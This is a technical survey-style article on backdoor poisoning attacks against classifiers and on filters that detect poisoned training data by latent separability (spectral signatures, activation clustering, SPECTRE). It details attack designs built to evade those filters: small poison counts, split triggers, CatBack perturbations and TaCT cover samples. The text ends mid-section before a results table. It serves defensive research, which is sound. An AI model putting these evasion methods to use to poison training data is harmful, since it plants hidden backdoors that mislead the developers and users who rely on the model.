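# Backdoor poisoning attacks designed to evade filters based on latent separability

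## How poisoned examples stand out in a model's representations

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker alters a small number of a machine-learning model's training examples. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described what is usually considered the first such attack on deep neural networks. Its backdoored classifier of US street signs lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs, but classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed-limit sign.

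Some defences try to find the poisoned examples and delete them before training the final model. In many attacks, a network that has learned a backdoor represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones, and these filters rely on this. Attackers have since looked for ways to remove the difference, and understanding their methods requires knowing what causes it.

### One grey pixel

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) describe an attack on it that a person looking through the data would probably miss. The attacker takes a picture of an aeroplane, turns one pixel near the bottom right grey, changes the label to "bird" and adds the picture to the training set. With several hundred such pictures in the set, the network learns what birds look like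 but also learns to associate a grey pixel in that spot with the label "bird". It still classifies clean planes correctly, but it classifies planes with the grey pixel as birds.

In this example "aeroplane" is the source class, the true class of the image that receives the trigger, and "bird" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. The doctored training pictures, which carry the trigger and the target label, are called payload samples. Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as installed when it succeeds about 90% of the time. For this pixel, 250 payload samples were too few to reach that rate and 500 were enough, while several other triggers worked with 250. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 92 to 93%, the same as for a network trained on clean data, so this standard check on a new model does not reveal the backdoor.

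Filters based on latent separability use a network's internal representations of images. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and the list at a hidden layer is called a latent representation. It is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Filters usually use the representation from the layer just before the output. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) write the classifier as $F = l \circ f$, where $f$ maps the image to its representation and $l$ is a single linear layer that predicts the class from that representation. The representation has 64 entries in the small ResNet-20 network used in their main experiments.

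Poisoned and clean examples of the target class tend to form distinct groups in a model's representation space, a tendency called latent separability. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) attributes this to the different features in their representations. For example, if an image of a plane with a trigger added is labeled "bird", its representation holds features of the plane and the trigger, while the representation of a real bird holds features of a bird.

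Filters that exploit latent separability share one procedure. The defender trains a network, called the detection model, on the whole suspect data set, including the poisoned examples. The defender then runs every training image through this model, sorts the representations by label, and looks within each label for a group that stands apart from the rest. Finally, the defender removes the suspected examples and trains the final model from scratch on the remaining data. This works only if the detection model learns the backdoor, because otherwise nothing in training would lead it to represent the trigger.

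### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues named their filter after the trace that poison leaves in the spectrum of a class's covariance matrix. For each label, it does the following:

1. Average the representations of all examples with that label, and subtract the average from each.
2. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$, the direction along which the class varies most.
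3. Give example $i$ the score $\tau_i = ((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v)^2$, its squared projection on that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned ones.

The reason this finds poison is a short piece of algebra. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the class be poison, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean representation of the clean group and that of the poisoned group. The covariance of the whole class is then the average of the two groups' own covariances, weighted by their sizes, plus one more term:

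$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

This term adds spread along the line joining the two means. If it is large enough, the top direction $v$ roughly follows that line, and the poisoned examples lie far out along it. Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and $\|\Delta\|^2 \geq 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, then some cut-off along $v$ puts less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of either group on the wrong side.

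The $\varepsilon$ in the denominator matters a good deal for everything that follows. When poison makes up 10% of a class, the guarantee needs the two means to be about 8 standard deviations apart. At 3% it needs about 14, and at 1% about 24. (The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, as the proof's makers say, and a filter may succeed where the guarantee does not apply. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the part to remember.)

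In practice, the clean and poisoned means were far enough apart for the filter to work. Adding the poisoned plane images to the bird class raised its largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Across the CIFAR-10 runs, with 250 or 500 poisoned images, one pass of the filter usually left fewer than ten of them and often none. The retrained network then sent triggered images to the target class about as rarely as a clean network did. The filter did worst when the network had only partly learned the backdoor, which leaves a weaker signature. With 250 images, one trigger reached an attack success rate of only 74.2%, and the filter left 57 poisoned images behind. With 500, the same attack reached 89.8%, and the filter left 7.

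The same procedure failed on raw pixels. Cruder statistics on the representations, such as the length of each vector or its projection onto a random direction, also failed.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look directly for two groups among the examples of a class. They take the last hidden layer's output for each example and reduce it to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis, because near and far points are hard to tell apart by distance when there are very many dimensions. Then they run 2-means, which divides the points into two clusters, each around its own centre.

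2-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains any poison, so Chen and colleagues propose three ways to tell whether a cluster is poisoned. The most reliable in their tests, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new model without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. The new model assigns most clean examples their own label and most poisoned ones their source class, as it did for 90 to 98% of poisoned examples in the experiments on handwritten digits. This requires an extra training run for every suspect cluster, so they also offer a faster rule based on size. Clean classes split roughly in half, 70/30 at the most uneven, whereas the smaller cluster in a poisoned class has about as many examples as were poisoned. Later tests often use this rule and delete any cluster below 35% of its class. The third and least reliable method scores how well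 two clusters fit the data, with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. For example, a class of traffic warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, against 58.6% for the same clustering of raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of a positive review. It also worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one varied class. But poison made up between 10 and 33% of the class in most of these tests, which made it easier to detect. On the traffic signs, a share of 10% or less did not install the backdoor.

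Tamang (2026) still uses the 2018 versions of both filters in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* because they remain the standard baselines. SPECTRE and SCAn are related but stronger filters. According to *SAGE* (2026), SPECTRE first rescales each class with robust estimates of its mean and covariance so that unusual directions stand out. SCAn tests statistically whether a class is a mixture of two groups.

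### Poison rate and class share

These filters work one class at a time, so the relevant figure is the share of poison within the target class. Papers more often report the poison rate, which is the share of the whole training set and is much smaller. For example, Qi and colleagues use 150 payload samples on CIFAR-10 by default, or 0.3% of the 50,000 training images. All 150 carry the target label, so they make up about 3% of that class, alongside about 5,000 genuine examples.

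By Tamang's general formula, poison makes up $p/(q+p)$ of the target class after the attack, where $p$ is the poison rate and $q$ is the class's original share of the data. The smaller the class, the more this fraction exceeds $p$. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), an attack on networks that process event-camera recordings, 59 altered examples were 1% of the target class and less than 0.1% of the training set. Readers have to check which percentage a paper means, since the "5%" of Tran and colleagues is 250 images relative to a class of 5,000, or 0.5% of the data.

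A filter can also fail because too many examples are poisoned. In Tamang's test on CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 10% made half of the target class poison, and the attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered images. Activation clustering caught none of the poisoned examples, possibly because its size rule ignores clusters larger than 35% of the class. The spectral score separated poisoned from clean examples barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.545, where 0.5 is chance).

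Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but the geometry of the score may. The clean group's mean lies at a distance $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ from the mean of the whole class, and the poisoned group's mean lies at $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$. When poison makes up 3% of the class, its mean is about 32 times as far from the class mean as the clean group's is. At 50%, the two means are equally far from the class mean on opposite sides, so their projections differ only in sign, which squaring removes. Results for the milder attacks in the same experiment are consistent with this, with an AUROC of 0.934 at a class share of about 9% and 0.811 at about 33%.

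### Why the groups separate

Researchers have offered two explanations for latent separability. Qi and colleagues present both as complementary heuristics, and nobody has shown how much each contributes.

One explanation, which goes back to Tran and colleagues, is that the trigger's signal dominates the representation. Suppose the trigger is a grey pixel added to images of planes that are labelled "bird". These images still contain wings and sky, which count towards the label "plane", so the network can output "bird" only if the trigger's contribution outweighs these features. Training increases that contribution because the pixel alone predicts the label almost perfectly. Since the last layer is linear, a contribution this strong means a large shift of the representation in a direction that favours "bird", and only poisoned examples undergo that shift. If this explanation is right, an attacker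 must keep the trigger's signal weak by poisoning the data in a way that discourages the network from classifying by the trigger alone.

The other account is that the network learns the trigger as a separate shortcut rule. It learns to classify images by their content and to output "bird" when the pixel is grey, two tasks that have little to do with each other. The second doesn't require the content, and nothing in training rewards the network for representing the two tasks' examples alike. On this account, the attacker must do more than make the trigger fainter. They must tie the backdoor to the image's content, so that the network cannot fit the poisoned examples without also using the features it relies on for ordinary ones.

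*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with labels to networks trained on the same data by a self-supervised method that never sees the labels. The poisoned images formed their own cluster in the networks trained with labels, but lay among other images of their true class in the self-supervised ones. As either explanation would predict, the separation comes from training a network end to end to connect the poisoned images with a label, rather than from the images themselves.

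Poisoned examples can separate from clean ones without resembling another class, though such a resemblance probably helps a filter. Chen and colleagues suspected that poisoned examples stand apart because they still look like their source class, and in their digit data the poisoned points did lie close to that class's clean points. But Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that adds the trigger only to images from the target class and leaves their labels correct. These poisoned images still clustered, although they had no other source class to resemble. The attack distorts the images before adding the trigger, which may account for part of the effect.

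A model can have a backdoor without its representations separating poisoned examples from clean ones. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applied activation clustering to speech language models and found an attack whose poisoned examples formed no apparent cluster within the target class.

### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Careful studies exclude inputs that already belong to that class. For a filter, the relevant rate is that of the final model, retrained after the filter removes suspected examples.

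A filter's elimination rate, or true positive rate, is the share of payload samples it removes. Its sacrifice rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean examples it removes by mistake. Neither rate means much without the other. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) compares filters on a classifier of spoken commands. Spectral signatures removed 70.27% of the poison but also 43.29% of the clean data, and the attack still succeeded 99.51% of the time. Activation clustering removed 4.23% of the poison and 24.39% of the clean data, which is worse than deleting examples at random.

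The sacrifice rate sometimes depends almost entirely on a filter's settings. Qi and colleagues set spectral signatures to remove 1.5 times the number of payload samples from every class, because the defender does not know which class is the target. With 150 payload samples, the filter removes 225 images from each of ten classes, or 2,250 in all. At most 150 of these can be poisoned, so even a perfect ranking would remove 2,100 clean images, or 4.2%. The filter sacrificed the same share when it eliminated 98.0% of the poisoned images in a plain BadNets attack.

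The silhouette score measures how separated two groups are, without reference to any filter. For one example, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its mean distance to the members of the other group. Its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the average over all examples is the score of the grouping. Values near 1 mean the groups are tight and far apart, and values near 0 mean they overlap. Qi and colleagues compute the score for the true division into poisoned and clean examples, which requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The six established attacks they tested scored between 0.26 and 0.47. Chen and colleagues compute it for the two clusters that 2-means finds, as a defender could, so their scores are not comparable with those of Qi and colleagues.

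### Whose model the filter examines

In a poison-only attack, the attacker only alters some of the training data, and the victim trains the model. Chen, Tran, Qi and their respective colleagues all assume this, although Tran's attacker may also know the victim's architecture and training algorithm. In a training-control attack, the attacker also chooses the training objective or trains the model outright. Gu and colleagues considered this situation in 2017, with a customer who outsources training to a company and checks only the accuracy of the finished network. Such a company could change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand. But Gu and colleagues mainly just poisoned the data, so their attack is now the standard example of a poison-only attack.

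A filter may use representations from a model trained by the defender or by the attacker. Against a poison-only attacker, the defender trains the detection model and picks its architecture, random seed and data augmentation, so the attacker can influence the representations only through the training examples. An attacker who trains the model can shape its representations directly. Tan and Shokri did so by adding a term to the training objective that penalises any detectable difference between poisoned and clean examples. A lack of separation in such a model is very weak evidence that the data are clean, because the model was trained to avoid separation. A defender who has the data can always train a new detection model, which the attacker's penalty does not affect.

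A poison-only attacker thus has the harder task. Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that the poisoned examples would have to produce representations like those of the target class under whatever architecture and settings the defender chose. At first glance, they saw no obvious way to do this.

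## Few poisoned examples and split triggers

The simplest way for a poison-only attacker to weaken the signal is to poison fewer images. The spectral signatures method scores images along the direction in which a class varies most. When few images are poisoned, that direction may be unrelated to the trigger.

### Why the top direction can miss the poison

If the clean and poisoned groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the class covariance from the previous section becomes

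$$\Sigma+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the poison's term shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while $\Sigma$ stays the same. A direction in which clean images vary a lot can therefore have the greatest variance overall, even if the trigger doesn't move images along it.

Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 125 poisoned ones, so that $\varepsilon$ is about 2.4%. The trigger shifts representations by 6 along a direction $a$, and clean images have variance 1 along $a$ and variance 4 along a perpendicular direction $b$. A plot of the class along $a$ would show two almost separate humps, six standard deviations apart. But the poison adds only $0.0238 \times 36 \approx 0.86$ to the variance along $a$, for a total of 1.86. This is still less than the variance along $b$, so principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest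 variance, returns $b$.

The two groups look the same along $b$, so the scores don't distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. The filter removes the 187 images (1.5 times 125) with the highest scores, and on average four or five of them are poisoned. The attacker would have to add about 505 poisoned images for the variance along $a$ to exceed the variance along $b$.

The remedy is to whiten the data, rescaling it so that clean images have variance 1 in every direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ halves distances along $b$ and leaves distances along $a$ unchanged. The class then has variance 1 along $b$ and 1.86 along $a$, so the first principal component is now $a$. If the groups are roughly normally distributed, removing the top 187 images now eliminates nearly all the poison, along with about 60 clean images.

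The defender doesn't know $\Sigma$, because the class already contains the poison. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class doesn't help PCA, since it gives every direction, including $a$, variance 1.

### The pixel attack with 125 images

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in real networks. They repeated the single-pixel attack of Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with trucks as the source class and deer as the target class, and varied the number of poisoned images. With 500, the spectral signatures filter removed 471 and the backdoor disappeared. With 125, or 0.25% of the training set, the filter removed none and the attack still succeeded 62.7% of the time. The filter failed in the range from about 64 to about 256 poisoned images, and at the low end of that range the attack itself becomes weak. Plots of the representations showed that the filter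 failed because the poisoned images overlapped with clean ones in the top two principal directions and were separate only in directions where clean images vary little.

The table gives results for this attack and for versions, explained in the next part, that split the trigger between two or three pixels. Every filter ran on the correct class and removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned.

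| Pixels | Poisoned images | Success, no filter | Spectral signatures removed | Success afterwards | SPECTRE removed | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 91.4% | 495 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 250 | 88.8% | 9 | 81.7% | 237 | 0.2% |
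| 2 | 125 | 10.6% | 0 | 13.9% | 118 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 34.8% | 122 | 0.0% |

The success rates are rough because Hayase and colleagues trained each poisoned model once and retrained it once per filter. In the single-pixel attack with 125 images, success rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after filtering, which they attributed to the loss of clean images. But in the three-pixel attack with 125 images, the filter also removed only clean images, and success fell from 61.6% to 34.8%. Chance differences between training runs could explain both changes.

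The point at which the filter fails also depends on the trigger and the classes. When the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes, the spectral signatures filter removed 19 of 500 poisoned images. With a single-pixel trigger and nine other pairs of source and target classes, it removed between 195 and 491 of 500. The failure can be abrupt, as one would expect if the top direction switches. In an attack that distorts images of deer, adds a trigger and keeps the correct label, the filter removed all the poisoned images when there were 250, but only one when there were 125. The attack succeeded 84.3% of the time with 125 poisoned images and 85.6% with 62.

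Activation clustering did no better on small attacks. Even when Hayase and colleagues specified which of its two clusters contained more poison, it removed only 11 of the 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger.

### Splitting the trigger

An attacker can make the poisoned images differ from one another instead of adding fewer of them. In an $m$-way attack, the attacker divides the payload samples into $m$ groups and gives each group a pixel with its own position and colour. At test time, the attacker puts all $m$ pixels on the same image.

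Suppose two pixels shift the representation by the same distance in perpendicular directions, and each appears on half of the poisoned images. By the covariance formula, the variance added in each direction is then about half of what a single pixel would have added. In the worked example, the attacker could add about 1,000 poisoned images, instead of 505, before PCA stopped picking $b$. At test time, the image gets both shifts at once. Splitting the trigger would not help if both pixels shifted the representation in the same direction, so the benefit depends on how differently the network represents them.

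With 500 poisoned images, the two-way attack succeeded 83.0% of the time with one pixel and 98.7% with both. Spectral signatures removed 172 of the 500 images, compared with 471 in the single-pixel attack. The retrained model still classified 91.4% of triggered images as the target class. With 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed nine.

Splitting has a cost, however. Each pixel appears on fewer training images, so the network has less opportunity to learn it, and the two-way attack with 125 images succeeded only 10.6% of the time. (The three-way attack with 125 images reached 61.6%, so the choice of pixels, or luck, must matter as well.)

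Splitting the trigger is an idea from federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data and send in model updates rather than the data. An attacker who controls several clients can give each one a different piece of the trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, argue that earlier work overstated the benefit of splitting because it compared several attackers with split triggers to one attacker with the whole trigger. In 875 training runs, adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. With a fixed number of attackers and the same tuning budget for split and whole triggers, splitting changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

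Hayase and colleagues avoided this confusion by keeping the total number of poisoned images fixed. But Lian and colleagues also found that training on pieces of a trigger produces several triggers that each partly work, rather than one combined trigger, and this may well apply to the attack by Hayase and colleagues. The best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success in models trained on pieces, against 19% in models trained on the full trigger. In the two-way pixel attack with 500 images, the figure was 84%, but in the three-way attack with 125 it was only 37%. A defender who checks a filtered model should therefore test the pieces separately too.

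### Checking more directions

Because the poison may lie outside the top direction, a defender can score training examples along several directions. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried this with 1 to 50 directions on models that summarise program code. Such models are easy to poison. Altering 1% of the training data gave a 100% attack success rate with all three kinds of trigger tested.

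In two thirds of the attack scenarios, other settings for spectral signatures worked better than the usual ones. In these scenarios, the best settings lowered the success rate after retraining by a further 41.67 percentage points on average, and in one case the rate fell from 100% to 4.29%. However, no setting was best in every scenario, and the settings that worked at low poison rates differed from those that worked at high ones. Le and colleagues also found that the elimination rate predicted the final attack success rate poorly. In the table above, too, removing 103 of 250 poisoned images lowered the success rate by only one point.

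Adding directions doesn't change how the filter scales them. A squared distance along a direction with high clean variance still counts for more than an equally unusual one along a direction with low clean variance.

### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE, a filter by Hayase and colleagues, estimates the covariance of the clean data despite the poison and uses it for whitening. It then needs a score that works for both weak and strong signals.

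SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions, because robustly estimating a covariance in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The representations in these experiments had 4,096 entries, so the estimate would need billions of examples, and a class had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE projects the class onto its top $k$ singular vectors, with $k$ at most about 100. If $k$ is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison. If $k$ is too large, it includes directions in which clean images have many extreme values, which distort the estimate. In one attack $k$ had to be at most about 55, and in another at least 85.

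The algorithm then robustly estimates the mean and covariance. It computes the covariance of the current points and searches for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies more among these points than it would in a Gaussian distribution with that covariance. A small group of distant points produces this extra variation. If the algorithm finds such a function, it sets aside the points where the function's values are most extreme and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it accepts the covariance. A similar loop estimates the mean.

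SPECTRE then subtracts the estimated clean mean from every point, poisoned ones included, and multiplies the result by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated clean covariance. The clean points now have variance close to 1 in every direction, so any direction with clearly higher variance is suspect.

Finally, it gives each whitened point $\tilde h_i$ a quantum entropy (QUE) score:

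$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened points and $\|\tilde\Sigma\|$ is their largest variance in any direction. The score is a squared length that gives more weight to directions with more variance. A direction with variance 1, as expected of clean data, gets weight 1, and the direction with the most variance gets weight $e^{\alpha}$. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha=4$, which makes the largest weight about 55. With $\alpha=0$ the score would be the plain squared length, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the squared projection on the direction with the most variance alone.

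Using only the top direction and using plain length each failed in some tests. In the single-pixel attack with 500 images, using only the top direction left 118 poisoned images behind, while $\alpha=4$ left none. The poison was so plentiful and spread over so many directions that the top direction was 35.7° away from the line between the two means. In the three-way attack with 62 images, the signal lay mostly in one direction. Plain length diluted it with irrelevant directions and left 22 poisoned images, while $\alpha=4$ left 5.

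SPECTRE removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones, and the defender retrains on the rest.

SPECTRE chooses $k$ by trying the whole procedure with each value. After each trial removal, it whitens the full class with the covariance of the remaining images and computes the mean QUE score. If the removal caught the poison, the remaining images give a good estimate of the clean covariance, and the poison stands out against it and raises the mean score. SPECTRE therefore keeps the $k$ with the highest mean. This removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, whereas a fixed $k$ of 20 missed all of it in at least one attack.

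SPECTRE finds the target class by running this search on every class and picking the one with the highest mean score. It chose correctly in every attack with a success rate above 33%. Because it then filters only that class, it removes few clean images. In the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, it removed about 65 clean ones, or 0.13% of the data.

### What SPECTRE caught and missed

SPECTRE reduced the success rate of every pixel attack in the table to 0.2% or less, and it did almost as well against the striped trigger. Among the attacks that used correctly labelled poisoned images, it removed every poisoned image in those with a success rate above 10%. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at about 91 to 93.5%.

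Hayase and colleagues also tested their defence with parts removed. Against the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the version without whitening removed none of them, ordinary whitening removed 51, and robust whitening removed 124 (their main results for this attack give 122). Against the three-way attack with 250 poisoned images, the three versions removed 0, 119 and 245 respectively. Ordinary whitening probably caught some of the poison because poisoned images can still be unusually far from the centre even when no direction has excess variance. Against some of the attacks that used correctly labelled images, it worked as well as robust whitening.

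Results for other pairs of classes were less uniform. SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 single-pixel images in all nine additional pairs, so using few poisoned images was not enough to defeat it. When the attacker also split the trigger three ways, SPECTRE removed none of the 125 images for deer labelled as automobiles, none for frogs labelled as birds, and one for dogs labelled as cats. The dog attack succeeded 53.3% of the time without a filter and 66.8% with SPECTRE. For aeroplanes labelled as trucks, SPECTRE removed 374 of 500 three-way images, but the remaining 126 were enough for the attack to succeed 57.6% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the two groups before the layer they examined.

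SPECTRE also requires the poison fraction, both to compute the robust estimate and to set how many images to remove. In three attacks, removing somewhat more or fewer images made little difference, as long as the number removed was at least the number poisoned. But all the main experiments used the true fraction, which a defender is unlikely to know. Le and colleagues criticise the same assumption in spectral signatures and suggest removing a fixed percentage of the data instead.

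### When robust whitening is necessary

SPECTRE came without a proof that it removes poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supplied one for a simplified case. They assume that the clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the poison is less spread out than the clean data in every direction. Let $\rho=\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\|$ be the distance between the two means after whitening with the true clean covariance, and let $\xi<1$ be the poison's largest variance on the same scale. If

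$$\rho \geq c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi},$$

the filter reduces the share of poison from $\varepsilon$ to at most a constant times $\varepsilon^m$, with probability 9/10. The power $m$ can be as high as one likes, but a higher power needs a larger constant $c_m$ and so a larger separation.

This condition is much less sensitive to the share of poison than Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures. When that share falls from 10% to 1%, the shift their guarantee requires grows by a factor of 3.2, while the separation required here grows by a factor of at most 1.4. This condition also uses the spread of the clean examples in the direction of the shift, whereas their bound uses the largest spread in any direction. In the worked example, their bound would require a shift of about 31 instead of 6.

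The proof follows the logic of that example. With enough data, robust whitening gives the clean group nearly equal variance in every direction, so the poison's term in the covariance determines the top direction. To show why the robust estimate matters, Wang and colleagues construct a case in which clean data vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poison sits at a single point along that direction. PCA without whitening picks a direction almost perpendicular to the poison. Along the chosen direction, the poison is near the centre of the clean data, so the filter removes clean examples and the share of poison rises. If the defender whitens with the ordinary covariance, all directions have equal variance and PCA effectively picks one at random. Robust whitening is unnecessary when the poison already lies along the direction of greatest variance, as it evidently did for most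 of the 500 single-pixel images.

The theorem is more useful as an explanation of why the method works than as a guarantee for any particular use. It requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ examples. With $d=50$ dimensions and a poisoned fraction of $\varepsilon=2.4\%$, that is more than 100 million, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. The proof also applies to the score that uses only the top direction, which Hayase and colleagues rejected in favour of $\alpha=4$.

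Wang and colleagues also found that in continuously trained federated systems, a backdoor builds up when a filter misses a few poisoned contributions in each round. With 15% of clients malicious, an attack on CIFAR-10 reached a 75.8% success rate despite SPECTRE. They reduced this to 1.4% by using SPECTRE to select data for a second model, stopping that model's training early, and consulting it whenever the main model predicted the target class.

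### CatBack and the size of the shift

More recent attacks still get past plain spectral signatures. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) attacks models that classify records in tables, such as census or bank data. It converts categories such as occupation into numbers, computes one perturbation that pushes records towards the target class, applies it to some training records and converts the numbers back into categories. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most of the paper's tests.

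They then ran spectral signatures with the true poison rate. Even with 2% of the data poisoned, which they considered the worst setting for the attacker, the defense failed in more than 75% of cases. It mostly caught the attack on the smallest data set, which concerns bank marketing. Lower poison rates made the attack harder to detect, but the share of records used to compute the perturbation mattered more. If the attacker uses only the records closest to the target class, a smaller perturbation is enough.

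The covariance formula may explain why this would matter so much, because the poison's contribution is proportional to its share of the class and to the square of the shift. Halving the shift therefore hides the poison about as well as removing three quarters of it. A weaker perturbation can also weaken the attack, as it did on the bank data at low poison rates.

Not all of these failures come from scarce poison, though. In the credit card data, the target class made up only 0.2% of the records, so a poison rate of 2% made that class about 91% poison. The problem there was too much poison, similar to Tamang's case in which half the class was poisoned. Tajalli and colleagues did not test SPECTRE, so it is unclear how many of the other cases its robust whitening would have caught.

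## Triggers that work on only one source class

Poisoning fewer images or splitting the trigger weakens the trigger's signal, but the network can still learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the rest of the image. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this in *Demon in the Variant* by making the backdoor depend on what the image shows. In their targeted contamination attack (TaCT), the trigger is meant to change the label only on images from a source class the attacker picks.

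### How far an ordinary trigger spreads

Tang and colleagues first tested how specific an ordinary trigger is to its source class. They used GTSRB, which has about 39,000 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They pasted a small box onto 200 signs from one class (0.5% of the training set), relabelled those signs as the target class, and trained a network on the modified data.

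The network classified 99.6% of triggered images from the source class as the target class. But it also classified 54.6% of triggered images across all classes that way, although the box had appeared only on source-class signs in training. When the researchers pasted the box onto random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class. So the trigger was nearly always enough when nothing else in the image indicated a class, and about half the time when something else did.

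Using more images from the same class made only a modest difference. The network misclassified 67.1% of all triggered images when 2,000 images came from one source class, compared with 95.8% when 2,000 images were spread over ten.

### Cover samples

TaCT restricts the trigger to one source class by adding cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. If the source class is stop signs and the target class is a speed limit, the payload samples are stop signs with the trigger, labelled "speed limit". The cover samples might be yield signs with the trigger, still labelled "yield". A network that outputs "speed limit" whenever it detects the trigger gets every cover sample wrong. To fit both sets, it has to output "speed limit" only when it detects both the trigger and the features of a stop sign.

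Cover samples limit the strength of the trigger's signal. In a toy model, the network chooses the target class, speed limit, when that class's score exceeds 1. In an ordinary attack, training can raise the trigger's contribution to 2 or to 10, because no training example penalizes the increase. With cover samples, the trigger must contribute less than 1, or the network would classify triggered yield signs as speed limits. The features of a stop sign must also contribute less than 1, or it would misclassify clean stop signs the same way. If each contributes 0.6, the network fits every training example, since only the two together exceed 1. A real network may not split the contributions so evenly, but the trigger no longer has to outweigh everything else in the image. If payload samples separate from clean ones because the trigger dominates, the separation should shrink.

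A small number of cover samples is enough to produce this effect. When payload samples from one class made up 2% of the GTSRB training set and cover samples made up 0.1%, or about 40 images, the network misdirected 97.0% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. An ordinary attack that poisoned 2.5% of the data, all from a single class, misdirected 63.2% of all triggered images. Raising the cover samples to 0.6% cut the rate for other classes to 4.8%, and raising them to 1% cut it only to 4.7%. Accuracy on clean signs stayed between 96.0% and 96.9%, about the same as for a network trained on clean data.

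Later attacks also use correctly labelled triggered images. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes an attack that, like TaCT, takes these images from outside the source classes. It reports that this attack is substantially harder to detect than attacks whose triggered images are all mislabelled. The attacks in the next section use correctly labelled triggered images drawn at random from every class, which are called regularization samples.

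### Which detectors failed

In plots of the target class along its first two principal components, the payload samples from an ordinary attack formed a separate cluster, while those from TaCT were mixed in with the clean images.

Tang and colleagues then tested four existing detectors. On GTSRB they trained 1,376 networks, covering every target class with 32 combinations of trigger and position. Each training set contained 800 payload samples (2%) and 400 cover samples (1%) from two classes, ten times as many cover samples as in the attack that misfired on 12.1% of other images. On CIFAR-10 they trained 320 networks, each with 1,000 payload and 1,500 cover samples.

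The table shows each detector's false alarm rate when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the poison. Activation clustering and Neural Cleanse flag whole classes, so their rates are the share of clean classes flagged. STRIP and SentiNet flag individual images when the trained model receives them.

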